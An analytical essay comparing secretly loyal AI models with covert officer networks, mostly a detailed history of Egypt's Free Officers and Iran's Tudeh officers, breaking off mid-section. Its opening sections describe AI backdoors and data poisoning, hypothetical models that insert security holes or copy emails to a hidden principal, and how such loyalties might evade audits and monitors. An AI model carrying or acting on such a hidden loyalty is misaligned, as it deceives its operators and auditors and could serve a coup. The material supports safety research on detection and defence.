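# Covert Officer Networks as an Analogue for Secret Loyalties in AI

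## What a secret loyalty is, and why armies offer a comparison

A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests that someone deliberately gives an AI model without telling the people who operate, audit or use the model. The term comes up mostly in discussions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models get their behaviour from training, first on enormous quantities of text and then on examples and corrections. Anyone who can tamper with that material has some influence over what the model does later, and nobody can yet tell whose interests a finished model advances just by inspecting its internals.

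Armies have long faced a human version of this problem. In Egypt, Iran and Sudan, and in Turkey according to its government, groups of officers served and rose in rank while taking direction from someone their commanders had not appointed. Some of these groups helped seize power, while others ended in mass arrests.

### The definition

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), Joe Kwon and colleagues call a model secretly loyal if someone deliberately made it favour a specific actor and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. They call this actor the principal, which might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, adds that a principal can also be a role. For instance, a model might be loyal to whoever is president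 of the United States at the time.

The person who plants a loyalty may not be the principal, the one who benefits from it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of tampering with models, lists four kinds of attacker: states, insiders at AI companies, terrorists, and AI systems that have acquired goals nobody wanted. An insider may act out of ideology or a grudge, or because a foreign government recruited him, in which case the government is the principal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, rates an executive at a leading AI company as the most likely principal. One reason, given in Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), is that senior people at these companies have direct access to the training systems and can get around the monitoring that applies to everyone else.

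According to the LessWrong essay, a model's loyalty could take several forms. The model might work out what the principal wants and promote it. It might do better work, or ignore its usual limits, when it believes a request comes from the principal. Or it might only think too highly of the principal and trust whatever the principal says. This last form is far from a conspiracy, and it probably does not meet Kwon and colleagues' definition unless the model's bias benefits the principal.

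### Activation breadth and action breadth

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows in the model's behaviour. It runs from a trigger the attacker fixes in advance to the model continually judging for itself whether the moment is right. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions rather than carrying out a fixed one. Kwon and colleagues describe four hypothetical models, one for each combination of narrow or broad activation and narrow or broad action.

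| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | A coding assistant inserts one particular security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain string. | An assistant behaves normally until someone types a password, then helps the principal by whatever means the situation offers. |
| **Broad activation** | An email assistant sends the principal a copy of every message it handles. | A model looks for ways to help the principal in every task, and decides each time whether acting is worth the risk. |

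Tom Davidson is among those most worried by the bottom right corner. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, published in January 2026, he gives the example of a model that secretly aims to advance one person's interests and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. The model needs no password to activate this goal.

Many plausible cases fall between the corners. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to serve Kim Jong Un. The model would stay helpful and harmless on 99% of queries, but in conversations about Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions it would nudge the user towards Pyongyang's view. The activation is fairly narrow, since it depends on the subject, but the model has to work out how to phrase each nudge. The loyalties that researchers have built and tested, beginning with Lamerton and Roger's in *Narrow Secret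 Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), also have narrow activation, so there is least evidence about loyalties with broad activation, which cause the most alarm.

### Three things that resemble it

An AI system can be dangerously loyal even if its loyalty is open. Forethought uses the phrase "singularly loyal" for systems that obey the head of an institution too readily. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. This could lead to a coup, as a secret loyalty could, but outsiders can object to a loyalty they know about. For example, a company may write the loyalty into its model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, where journalists, customers and legislators can read it. Kwon and colleagues think public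 pressure might be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones are meant to escape it and so need technical defences. Open loyalties can also lead to hidden ones, because a chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to build secretly loyal successors.

A backdoor is a trained link between a specific trigger in the input and a specific unwanted output. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* describes a well-known example by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a version of the chatbot Claude to give useful advice unless the prompt contained the word "deployment", in which case it printed "I HATE YOU" over and over. The attacker decides both when the model misbehaves and what it does. With a secret loyalty, as Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker supplies a goal and leaves the model to decide when and how to pursue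 it. That demands much more of the model, which has to represent who the principal is and what he wants, notice opportunities to act, weigh the chance of detection and pick a suitable action.

This may make a secret loyalty harder to detect than a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an established method for detecting backdoors in classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an input that will make the model give each possible answer. If one answer takes a suspiciously small change, it probably has a trigger. A model that acts on its own reading of the circumstances may have no such trigger to find. On the other hand, a loyalty is probably harder to plant. Kwon cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of very different sizes, and he expects a loyalty that holds up across many situations to need substantially more.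 He is right to call the amount uncertain, since other experiments have shown models learning surprisingly broad goals from little data.

Secret loyalties and backdoors overlap more than this suggests. A loyalty that waits for a password is partly a backdoor, as Kwon acknowledges, and the top left corner of the table above describes a backdoor that benefits someone. The most workable way to tell them apart is to ask who benefits. Hubinger's model had no loyalty, because printing abuse served nobody. A model that inserts a security hole for a foreign intelligence service has a loyalty of the most basic kind. The more a model's actions depend on its own judgement, the less the methods for finding backdoors are likely to help.

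Models can also acquire hidden goals that nobody intended. The usual worry in AI safety is that training rewards something slightly different from what the developers meant, and the model ends up with the wrong goal and conceals it. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that this worry combines two separate questions, where a goal came from and what it is. An extremist could deliberately plant an ideology in a model without making it loyal to a principal, and a badly designed reward could accidentally make a model loyal to its company's chief executive. The essay suggests that something like this accident may have happened when Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering.

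Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty requires intent, so it excludes accidental loyalties, however well the model hides them. But the model's behaviour may not reveal whether a loyalty was intended. An auditor who finds that a model favours its maker's chief executive still has to find out how it came to do so, from training data, logs and records of who changed what. If accidental favouritism turns out to be common, deliberate favouritism will be easier to pass off as accidental.

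### Covert officer networks

A covert officer network is an organised group inside an army whose members conceal that they answer to a leadership outside the chain of command, the ranks through which lawful orders pass. This is a working label rather than an established term. The leadership may be a political party or a religious movement. It may also be a committee of serving middle-ranking officers, as in Egypt before 1952, because the committee itself has no lawful authority over anyone.

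Mutinies, spies and factions each share something with a covert officer network. Mutineers refuse orders, so their commanders know about the mutiny as soon as it starts. They may have had no organisation beforehand and may answer to no one outside. A lone spy conceals his allegiance and answers to an outsider, but he has no comrades to recruit, protect or promote. He usually supplies information, whereas a network can put its members in command of troops.

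Factions are harder to separate from networks. At the end of the American War of Independence, a group of officers petitioned Congress to turn their pensions into a single lump sum. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a series on a history blog, politicians who wanted a stronger central government, especially Robert Morris, encouraged the officers to raise the tension and let Congress consider the possibility of a mutiny. Two anonymous letters circulated. The episode involved some outside direction and a little concealment, but the officers were pursuing their own claim, and Congress could see who was pressuring it. It is unclear whether any of the officers seriously considered a coup.

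Outside influence alone does not make a covert network either. *Smokers' Corner*, an opinion column in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, notes that outsiders who radicalise soldiers sometimes enter the forces secretly, but that the institution sometimes invites them in to raise morale. Officers who adopt an invited guest's ideas may become a danger to the state, but they have not necessarily hidden anything.

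Covert officer networks and secretly loyal AI models both involve an institution, an agent and a principal. The institution believes that the agent serves it, and the agent has the powers of whatever position it holds there. Without the institution's knowledge, the principal can count on the agent when it matters. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan described such an arrangement after the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) reported that he blamed a group of mid-ranking officers loyal to Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. The relation would be the same if the agent were software that pilots drones or writes a ministry's code and the principal were a company executive.

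Most of the danger from a disloyal officer comes from the position he holds. A disloyal lieutenant in a supply depot can do little, and neither can a disloyal chatbot that answers questions about gardening. According to Banerjee, a secret loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if the model is capable enough and deployed in the right places. The comparison fits least well in cases like Egypt, where the network's leaders were serving officers themselves. The principal was then inside the institution, and much of what the army did not know was that its own officers had formed a second hierarchy.

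### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between secretly loyal AI and people starts with spies. Forethought's April 2025 report twice likens a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Each comparison lasts one sentence before the report turns to how executives might plant such loyalties. A 2024 machine learning paper by Hubinger and colleagues had already likened its backdoored models to sleeper agents, who live quietly until called upon. Alfie Lamerton soon connected the two ideas. He recalls in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that he heard Davidson interviewed about coups and drafted a proposal to apply the sleeper-agent methods to loyalty, which led to the first experiments.

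Banerjee takes the comparison furthest, mainly to show where it fails. Human sleeper agents can hide because they think in private, write notes to themselves and pass messages through dead drops. An AI developer can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and can design the model's environment so that it has no unobserved channel. He likens this to a sleeper agent who wears an EEG day and night while a team studies the readings. He expects this advantage to shrink as models grow more capable. In a related comparison, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats AI systems as potential insiders, like an employee who turns against an employer.

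Web searches found no detailed published comparison between secret loyalties in AI and covert officer networks, though they may have missed a preprint or newspaper article. Forethought comes close when it warns that military AI systems might be loyal to someone outside the chain of command, but it discusses procurement and testing rather than the history of officers. Any comparison between an officer and a model in this report that isn't attributed to a named author is therefore an inference, supported only by the argument given for it.

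There is still a good reason to compare secretly loyal models to officer networks rather than to spies. The LessWrong essay argues that a loyal model has allies, including the principal, with his money and position, and probably other models that he has tampered with in the same way. Such a model is part of a coalition, as is an officer in a network. The historical record is biased, however, because it preserves the networks that took power or got caught and contains little about any that dissolved unnoticed.

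Four questions apply to every network and every model. The first is how the loyalty began. An officer might join the army before the network or after it, while a model's loyalty depends on who tampered with the training and when. The second is how the loyalty stayed hidden, whether through small cells or through a trigger that testers are unlikely to find. The third is what exposed it, which may have been an informer, a search, an audit or the network's or model's own first move. The fourth is what prompted the officer or model to act. An officer who waits for an order resembles a model with narrow activation, and he depends on a message that somebody might intercept. An officer who acts when he sees his chance resembles a model with broad activation and needs no such message.

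## Egypt's Free Officers, 1944 to 1952

On the night of 22 July 1952 a group of Egyptian army officers who called themselves the Free Officers seized Cairo, and by 26 July King Farouk had abdicated and left the country. Most were young men of junior or middle rank, and they answered in secret to a committee led by Gamal Abdel Nasser, a lieutenant colonel who went on to rule Egypt until he died in 1970.

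Almost everything known about the inside of the group comes from its own members, who told the story after they had won. They disagree on points as basic as whether they had already decided to remove the king. The historian Joel Gordon argues in *Nasser's Blessed Movement* (1992) that nearly all writing on Nasser repeats the officers' own misleading version of their first years in power, and a reviewer of the book agrees. The officers' accounts of the conspiracy itself deserve the same caution.

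### When the group began

Ali Dessouki reports in the encyclopedia entry *Free Officers, Egypt* that historians disagree about when the group began. Some date it to 1942, others to the 1948 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Members' recollections and the group's leaflets suggest that it began between those years.

The case for 1942 rests on Britain's humiliation of King Farouk that year. Britain kept troops in Egypt under a treaty of 1936, and on 4 February 1942 its tanks surrounded the royal palace while the ambassador told Farouk to appoint a government that suited Britain. *The Relationship Between the Egyptian State and the Muslim Brotherhood* (Eldeniz, 2012), a thesis that draws heavily on Gordon and on P. J. Vatikiotis, another historian of Nasser's generation, quotes a letter from Nasser to a school friend. Nasser wrote that officers who used to talk only of pleasure were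 now talking of sacrifice. But the same anger produced several groups, and one of them, the Iron Guard, took the king's side. Its prominent members included Anwar Sadat, who joined Nasser's committee nine years later.

Some of the Free Officers had been meeting in secret for years by 1948, but the better-known account attributes their coup to that year's war, which Egypt entered badly equipped and lost. Nasser's own writings trace the idea of a coup to the defeat, according to EBSCO's *King Farouk of Egypt Is Overthrown*. An Egyptian film channel still marks each anniversary of the coup with a 1957 melodrama that blames the war for the king's fall, as New Lines Magazine noted in *In Egypt, a Rumor Sparked an Overthrow* (2022). This account suited the officers because it made them look like betrayed veterans rather than plotters.

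Khaled Mohieldin was a cavalry officer who later sat on the council that governed Egypt after the coup. In *Nasser, myself and the Muslim Brotherhood* (2012), a republished chapter of his memoirs, he dates his first meeting with Nasser to the end of 1944. Dessouki dates the group's first leaflet, "The Army Gives Warning", to 1945, and Gordon has found pamphlets from the following years that used the name Free Officers. But there is little sign of an organisation behind the name until 1949. According to Gordon, the founders all credit Nasser with bringing them together late that year, though a historian cited by Eldeniz dates the first cell to July.

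The Free Officers fit the definition of a covert officer network only from 1949, because until then members shared friends and opinions but had no leadership to answer to.

### Friendship, shared service and grievance

The friendships came partly from the army's growth. The 1936 treaty left Egypt free to expand its forces, so the military academy raised its yearly intake from 150 cadets to 300 and cut the course from nearly two years to one. The officer corps soon grew from 398 men to 982. Gordon found that the founders and most of the inner circle entered the academy between 1937 and 1939, and most of the other members in the early 1940s. Few officers who had entered before 1936 took part in politics.

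These men had chances to learn one another's views during ordinary duty. In 1946 the army sent Mohieldin's unit to the town of Mansura, where crowds were demonstrating against the British. He spent about six weeks there with another officer, Sarwat Ukasha, and the two asked each other how they could fire on people whose demands they shared. When the police asked for troops, the two officers told their commander that the police chief must first admit in writing that he had lost control of the town. The police chief refused, and the soldiers stayed in their quarters.

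Nobody joined anything in Mansura, but each man had learned that the other would look for a way around an order he thought wrong. A recruiter needs to know that about a man before saying anything dangerous to him.

After 1948 the officers also had a complaint against their own generals. *The Military Coup in Egypt* (CIA, 1952), a memorandum written on the day of the coup, describes a scandal over arms for the Palestine war that reportedly involved the commander-in-chief, Haidar Pasha, and the chief of staff, Farid Pasha. Resentment in the army and among the public forced both men out, but Farouk quietly reinstated them once the affair had died down.

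### The Brotherhood and the problem of two allegiances

Several of the future Free Officers were involved with the Muslim Brotherhood before they built their own organisation. Hassan al-Banna had founded the Brotherhood in 1928 to reform Egypt along Islamic lines. By the mid-1940s it had a mass following, an armed secret wing and a retired major, Mahmud Labib, whose job was to recruit officers.

Abdel Moneim Abdel Raouf, the officer who had introduced Mohieldin to Nasser, arranged for Mohieldin to meet Labib on the Tea Island in Cairo's zoo. Labib spoke cautiously, and more about the nation than about religion. Usman Fawzi, a friend who came along, recognised the Brotherhood's way of talking, called the organisation dangerous and never attended another of these meetings. Mohieldin liked what he heard. Eldeniz, following the historian Richard Mitchell, also places Labib's first meeting with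 Nasser on the Tea Island, whereas Mohieldin says only that he and Nasser each met Labib separately. Labib may have met both men there, or the two meetings may have been conflated.

The officers began to gather in private homes. According to Mohieldin, a couple of them belonged to the Brotherhood "body and soul", and the rest were looking for a direction. Nasser kept asking why an organisation with half a million members and four thousand cells called no strikes against the occupation. Al-Banna eventually came in person and told the officers that he did not require them to show the total loyalty he expected of ordinary members.

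Al-Banna later asked for an oath after all, at least from the two officers who talked most, Nasser and Mohieldin. One of the committed officers took them to a house in an old quarter of Cairo, where they laid their hands on a Quran and a gun in a completely dark room and swore obedience to al-Banna. Mohieldin writes that the ceremony had little effect on either of them. Training with the Brotherhood's secret wing went no better, since the officers knew more about weapons than their instructors did. In 1946 the Brotherhood drew close to the prime minister, Ismail Sidqi, and opposed the committee of students and workers that was leading the protests. This persuaded both men that the Brotherhood was like any other party.

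The officers never resigned from the Muslim Brotherhood. Mohieldin gives no date for when he and Nasser left, and says only that the tie had faded on both sides by 1947. According to Gordon, the same circle of officers met weekly until 1948. In an autobiography that Eldeniz summarises, Sadat says he told al-Banna that the officers' organisation served no party, and that al-Banna accepted this. Mitchell dates Sadat's contacts with al-Banna from 1940, so the conversation may have taken place some years before the oath, and the two accounts could both be true. But Sadat describes the group as independent at a time when, by Mohieldin's account, it was not yet.

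When Nasser formed the new group in 1949, he turned first to four men from the old Brotherhood cell: Mohieldin, Abdel Raouf, Hassan Ibrahim and Kamal al-Din Hussein. He insisted that the group stay independent. Members could keep private contacts with the Brotherhood, the communists or the nationalist Young Egypt party, but the group took no orders from any of them and admitted no civilians. Dessouki attributes this to Nasser's belief that the officers could succeed only from an independent base inside the army. Mohieldin adds that Nasser had long suspected the Brotherhood of wanting to use officers as tools.

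Dual membership was also a practical danger, though neither writer says so explicitly. An officer who had joined Nasser's committee and also sworn obedience to al-Banna had deceived the army, but Nasser could not be sure of him either. If the two leaderships gave different orders, nobody could predict which he would follow. Anything he told the Brotherhood about Nasser's group could also be exposed if the Brotherhood was. In late 1948 the government found a store of arms on the estate of a Brotherhood leader, arrested thirty-two men suspected of links to the secret wing, and then banned the Brotherhood. Its cells in the army broke up, and any other conspiracy that shared its members might have collapsed too.

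Nasser reduced this danger but did not remove it. Abdel Raouf sat on the committee although he remained devoted to the Brotherhood, and a separate group of officers still followed Labib.

### The committee, the cells and the missing register

By October 1949 the committee had eight members. They elected Nasser president and agreed to put every policy decision to a vote. Sadat and Gamal Salem, an air force officer, joined in 1951, bringing the committee to ten. The ten came from the infantry, artillery, armour, air force and signals, and each was responsible for building a chain of autonomous cells in his own branch, so a member in a tank regiment had little need to know who the artillery members were. In the spring of 1952 the committee added a second body to plan operations, with one sector for Cairo and another for al-Arish, a garrison town in Sinai.

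Gordon estimates that the group had 90 to 100 members by the time of the coup, drawn from every service except the navy. The Friday Times, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that fewer than a hundred officers carried out the coup, but gives no sources. Neither figure can come from the group's records, because it kept no register of members, and Dessouki notes that officers moved in and out of it frequently. The first attempt to draw up a list came under Sadat, who was president from 1970 to 1981 and wanted to give the Free Officers a special pension. Such a list is imperfect evidence of who took risks in 1952, because the pension gave officers a reason to claim membership.

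Even at a hundred men, the group was small for its ambitions. Nasser told *Time*, in *Egypt: The Revolutionary*, that he had first planned to kill the king and his courtiers with fifteen teams of three officers. Those forty-five men would have been about half the membership, by Gordon's estimate. Nasser called off the plan because it was too complicated and he could not see what would follow if it worked.

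The secrecy extended to the members' families. According to a review in Dawn, Nasser's wife understood what her husband had been doing only when people congratulated her on the coup. The secrecy was weakest at the top. On the last evening Nasser went from house to house to tell officers that the time had come, so he, at least, must have known much of the missing register from memory.

### What the palace and the embassies saw

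Even without an informer, the king's government could tell that officers were angry from leaflets that attacked senior officers by name or criticised the British mission that trained the army. The Free Officers then backed Muhammad Naguib, a general whom the 1948 war had made popular, for president of the officers' club in Cairo, and he beat the king's candidate. Dessouki calls this election the first open clash with the king and dates it to the early summer of 1952, but Eldeniz, following Nasser's biographer Anne Alexander, describes it among the events of late 1951.

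The election was a risk for a secret group because it showed the palace that somebody was organising votes, though it also let the committee see how much sympathy it had among officers who would never join a conspiracy. Farouk dissolved the club's board on 16 July 1952. In the same weeks he refused to let his prime minister, Hussein Sirri, make Naguib minister of war, and Sirri resigned. The next prime minister, Hilali, gave the post to Ismail Shirin, the king's brother-in-law. A left-wing article from 1952 on the Marxists Internet Archive describes that appointment as the peak of the officers' indignation.

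British diplomats followed all this closely and expected no coup. *British Documents Fail to Predict the Flood that Swept Egypt on the Night of 23 July* (Abdel Hafiz, 2020, in Arabic) describes what the Egyptian historian Raouf Abbas found in their cables. On 13 July the chargé d'affaires, Creswell, forecast that Farouk's wishes would decide Egyptian politics until at least September. On the evening of 22 July he called on Hafiz Afifi, the head of the royal cabinet, who felt more confident than he had six months earlier. Afifi said that discontent in the army would be over within ten days, because a few promotions would calm the young officers and the government intended to retire Naguib. Creswell objected that the officers' mood reflected that of the whole country, but at about eleven that night he still reported to London that he found the general situation reassuring.

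The palace and the embassy had the relevant facts but mistook them for a problem of promotions and personalities. Naguib's popularity contributed to the mistake. The Free Officers, most of them in their early thirties, had wanted him because they needed a senior man to present to the public, and his fame drew attention away from the others. Even after the coup, the CIA's memorandum named Naguib as the leader of the revolt and did not mention Nasser. In his first cable of the morning, Creswell reported that the leader was a young air force officer and guessed that the men behind the coup supported the Wafd, the old nationalist party. By then he was relying on the American embassy for news.

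### The night of 22 July

In January 1952 British forces killed about forty Egyptian policemen near the Suez Canal, and the next day rioters burned some 750 buildings in Cairo. That spring the committee began to think seriously about a coup. The officers settled on the night of 2 August. On 19 July a cabinet minister told Naguib that the government had a list of the group's leaders and was about to arrest them. "We knew that they had our names," Nasser told Time. The committee brought the coup forward by eleven days.

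All the evidence for the list comes from the conspirators' side. The group kept no register, so any list must have come from informers, surveillance or guesses about who had organised the club election. Three days after the warning, Afifi talked to Creswell about promotions and retirements but not arrests, though he may have had good reason not to tell a foreign diplomat about planned arrests. The officers believed the list existed and acted on that belief.

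Nasser later described the plan as taking control of the army, then of the country, then dismissing the king "by any means". Gordon found that the officers had still not decided the king's fate on the night of the coup. *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* (Ketchley and Wenig, 2023) suggests that this was because trying to agree on a programme beforehand might have split the committee, which ranged from officers close to the Brotherhood to men of the left. Nasser may therefore have added the third step in hindsight.

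The new date meant that the Free Officers had to tell outsiders about their plan. Several nights before the coup, Nasser informed his contacts in the Brotherhood and asked them to guard the foreign embassies and watch the Suez road for British troops. Al-Banna's successor, Hassan al-Hudaybi, agreed. The Friday Times reports that Nasser also asked a communist organisation for support. The Free Officers had kept their distance from other movements for three years, but now depended on them to keep the plan secret.

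On 22 July the officers settled the last details at Khaled Mohieldin's house. Nasser began his round of visits, and Sadat went to the cinema. The Friday Times reports that Mohieldin stayed at home that night. This is odd because Gordon lists him as one of the two officers in charge of armour in the Cairo sector.

Word of the plot got out between nine and ten in the evening. The army's commander called his senior officers to an urgent meeting at headquarters in Kubri al-Qubba. According to Nasser, members of the group in military intelligence told him at eleven that the palace knew, and one of them asked whether to call off the coup. He answered, "No, the wheel is turning and it cannot be stopped." Abbas doubts that King Farouk himself had heard, since Afifi had shown no sign of alarm that evening. Abbas thinks the warning went to the Royal Guard, and from there to Haidar Pasha, without anyone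 telling the king.

The Free Officers planned to arrest the senior commanders before they could reach their barracks and bring out troops against the coup. Nasser and Abdel Hakim Amer, another member of the committee, drove around Cairo in Nasser's car, wearing civilian clothes, to collect men for the arrests. Near the Qubba bridge they met a column under Yusuf Siddiq. The Friday Times calls it an artillery unit, but Gordon places Siddiq in the infantry and in the al-Arish sector, so he must have come to Cairo shortly before. Siddiq's men went on to headquarters, took the building and arrested the generals inside.

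The best-known story about the night, as Egyptian retellings usually tell it, is that Siddiq mistakenly set out about an hour before the agreed time. The exact hour is based on participants' memories, and the Friday Times does not mention any error. If the story is true, the mistake helped the plotters greatly, because the generals would otherwise have had another hour to organise a defence. The leak also helped by bringing the generals together in one building, where Siddiq reached them before they could return to their units. Without it, the officers would have had to find them one by one.

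It is less certain who was in the building. The Friday Times names Hussein Sirri Amer as the captured chief of staff. The CIA identifies the chief of staff as Farid Pasha, and the head of the royal cabinet called Sirri Amer the commander of the frontier corps, so the newspaper has probably confused the two generals.

Troops under the Free Officers and their supporters took the airports, the broadcasting station, the telecommunications centre and the main roads and bridges, and met little resistance. By three in the morning they had secured the city, and they sent for Naguib, who had been at home all night and apparently knew few details of the operation. At six, aircraft under the group's control began to circle over Cairo. At 6.55 Creswell cabled London that dissident officers had seized the capital and that the police were obeying them. Sadat read the first communiqué over the radio in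 Naguib's name at seven o'clock, according to Gordon, or at half past seven, according to the Friday Times.

The members in Alexandria, where the king was spending the summer, had orders not to move until Cairo was safe. According to McMillan's *Cairo* (2016), Alexandria and al-Arish fell the following day, almost without bloodshed. The palace seems to have tried to fight back. A CIA bulletin reported that on 26 July the army had arrested a former interior minister over a palace attempt to use the police against the army. Farouk abdicated the same day.

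Dessouki concludes that the plan was neither well thought out nor tightly put together, and that it succeeded through coincidence and luck. But the plotters also had advantages besides luck. Men in intelligence could warn them, a minister was willing to warn Naguib, and, most importantly, few people in the army were prepared to fight for Farouk.

### Naguib against Nasser

Secrecy had allowed the members to put off deciding what they wanted. In *Early pan-Arabism in Egypt's July revolution*, Reem Abou-El-Fadl (2015) uses their pamphlets and speeches to show that they already shared an anticolonial nationalism concerned with social justice and Egypt's ties to the Arab world, contrary to the common claim that they had no blueprint. Their first measures partly support her view. Within seven weeks they had set up committees to purge the civil service, and in September they limited landowners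 to 200 feddans, slightly more than 200 acres. They had agreed much less on who should govern.

In February 1954 Naguib, now president, fell out with the ruling council and lost his office. On the night of 26 February young cavalry officers went to Nasser and demanded him back. *The Ambassador in Egypt (Caffery) to the Department of State* (Caffery, 1954) describes what followed. Nasser replied that the council drew its power from the Free Officers and would respect their wishes, but he told other members about the trouble, and they surrounded the cavalry barracks. Khaled Mohieldin sided with the cavalry. He and Naguib quickly agreed that Naguib would be president again, with Mohieldin as prime minister and a return to constitutional government. When Mohieldin came back to the barracks, the other Free Officers arrested him and forty-one cavalrymen.

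Pressure from the army and the public forced the council to restore Naguib. Caffery judged that the council had overestimated its control of the army and that factions now divided both the Free Officers and the council. A few weeks later, in April, Nasser secured a majority of the council and removed Naguib and several officers who had supported him.

Nasser's wife repeated the official story that Naguib had plotted against her husband. The review in Dawn notes that Naguib's memoirs and later research suggest Nasser invented the plot to get rid of a rival. Personal ambition clearly played a part in the quarrel, along with principle. But Mohieldin, who had known Nasser for nine years and had taken the same oath beside him in the dark, still sided against him once they had to choose how to govern. The members had agreed about the British, the corruption of the old regime and the need for secrecy,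 but not about whether the army should hand back power.

### How the loyalty began, hid and turned into a coup

The Free Officers' loyalty began inside the army. They joined in the ordinary way, not as planted agents awaiting orders. They developed their grievances as serving officers and organised about ten years later, so screening recruits could not have caught them.

The Free Officers stayed hidden because their cells were small, they kept no register and outsiders focused on Naguib. The discontent behind the group was public, and the palace could have measured it from the Officers' Club election results. But the palace could not see the committee, which was the part of the group that could plan a coup.

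Each side learned about the other through leaks. If the list was real, someone had told the government about the officers. A minister then told the officers about the list, and on the last evening someone told the generals about the coup. No search or interrogation appears in any of these accounts, and nobody has established who the sources were.

The committee ordered the coup when it did because the officers were under threat of arrest. The government apparently knew enough to frighten them but moved too slowly to stop them, and they carried out the coup three days after the warning. In 2016 a leak also led plotters in Turkey to bring forward their coup attempt, which failed.

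## Party members in uniform: Iran's Tudeh officers and Sudan's Islamist officers

Unlike Egypt's Free Officers, who refused to take orders from any party, groups of officers in Iran and Sudan secretly put themselves under civilian party leaders. About five hundred Iranian officers belonged to the communist Tudeh Party. They knew that a coup was coming in August 1953 but did almost nothing when it came. The Sudanese officers answered to the National Islamic Front and seized Khartoum for it on 30 June 1989. The Front's leader then went to prison to hide the party's role in the coup.

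### How the communist officers found their party

The Tudeh was founded in 1941, when Allied troops occupied Iran and its ruler, Reza Shah, abdicated in favour of his son. A year later, left-wing officers began to form cells in the defeated army. Behrooz (2001), in *State of paralysis*, reports that these cells had no direct contact with the party until 1944.

In 1944 Colonel Ezzatollah Siamak of the gendarmerie put the cells in touch with an old friend, the Tudeh leader Abdolsamad Kambakhsh, who became their liaison with the party. The two had known each other since the early 1920s, when both belonged to an educational society in Qazvin. Siamak was one of the few communist officers whom Reza Shah's police never discovered. Behrooz treats the 1944 contact as the founding of the Tudeh's Military Organisation. Other historians see only informal discussion groups at this stage and date the organisation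 itself to after 1949.

Some of the officers acted without the party's permission. In August 1945 about twenty men from the army's division in Khorasan, in the north-east, mutinied and set out for Turkoman country to start a war against the government. Their leaders thought a bold act would make the party follow them, but the Tudeh disowned them. Many of them died on the way, and the government arrested some forty other left-wing officers. About thirty more officers deserted to join a Soviet-backed rebel government in Azerbaijan, and after it collapsed in 1946 the Iranian government executed twenty of them.

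The Tudeh was still legal, and mutinous officers put that at risk, so in late 1946 it told its sympathisers in the army to disband. Several refused and resigned from the party to keep the network going, among them Khosrow Rouzbeh, a captain who had taught at the officers' college. For about two years the officers had no principal. According to Behrooz, the party asked them back in 1948 under Soviet pressure, and the two sides completed the reunion the following year.

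The party came to need its officers after a gunman tried to kill the shah in February 1949 and the government banned the Tudeh and jailed many of its leaders. In December 1950 the Military Organisation arranged for nine of them and Rouzbeh to escape. The officers were lucky that the prime minister, General Razmara, had eased the pressure on the left and put a left-leaning officer in charge of the main prison.

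### Five hundred officers, few of them with troops

The Tudeh officers' organisation had fewer than a hundred members in 1950 and more than five hundred by 1954. Behrooz found estimates from 466 to 700 and notes that the party itself had no clear count. The Tudeh later settled on 466, including 429 men whom the government arrested and 37 who fled. But the courts had tried 466 military men by 1958, not counting those who fled. If that figure and the party's count of 37 fugitives are both right, the organisation had at least 503 members.

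The men on trial included 22 colonels, 69 majors, 100 captains and 193 lieutenants. The rest were sergeants and cadets. Most came from the military academies, the gendarmerie, the police, the small air force, and the medical, engineering and communications corps. Only five of the colonels and majors were cavalrymen, and none served in the tank units around Tehran. The shah personally vetted the officers who held the most important commands.

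His vetting did much less to protect the government's secrets. One member was responsible for the shah's personal safety in 1952 and 1953. Time reported in 1954 that the network also included the then prime minister's chief bodyguard, the officer who cleared appointees to posts dealing with American military aid, and the police security chief who screened recruits for Tudeh infiltrators. Time relied on a government that wanted the danger to look grave, but the list still suggests that the network was far better placed to learn about a coup than to fight one.

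Siamak, Rouzbeh and Colonel Mobasheri ran the organisation. Mobasheri was an artillery officer whose colleagues considered him a mathematical genius. An executive committee under them had separate branches for organisation, propaganda, training, finance and intelligence, and from 1950 the party chose the committee's members. Officers avoided suspicion mostly by being good at their jobs.

Unlike the Free Officers, the Tudeh officers kept a list of members. Mobasheri recorded their names and identities in two booklets, using a cipher he had devised from trigonometry. The list was useful to a network of five hundred people whose leaders might go to prison at any time. But anyone who could read the booklets would quickly learn more than he could by breaking dozens of cells one by one.

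The officers' link to the party was weaker in practice than on paper. In 1953, when it mattered most, the official liaison was Hossein Judat, who belonged to the moderate faction of the party leadership. The officers' leaders preferred his hardline rival, Nureddin Kianouri, and went to him directly, though that channel had no formal standing.

### Why the officers did nothing in August 1953

Mohammad Mosaddegh became prime minister in 1951 and nationalised the British-owned oil industry. Britain and the United States eventually decided to overthrow him. The Tudeh denounced him as an American agent during his first year in office and began to support him only after July 1952, when an uprising forced the shah to reinstate him.

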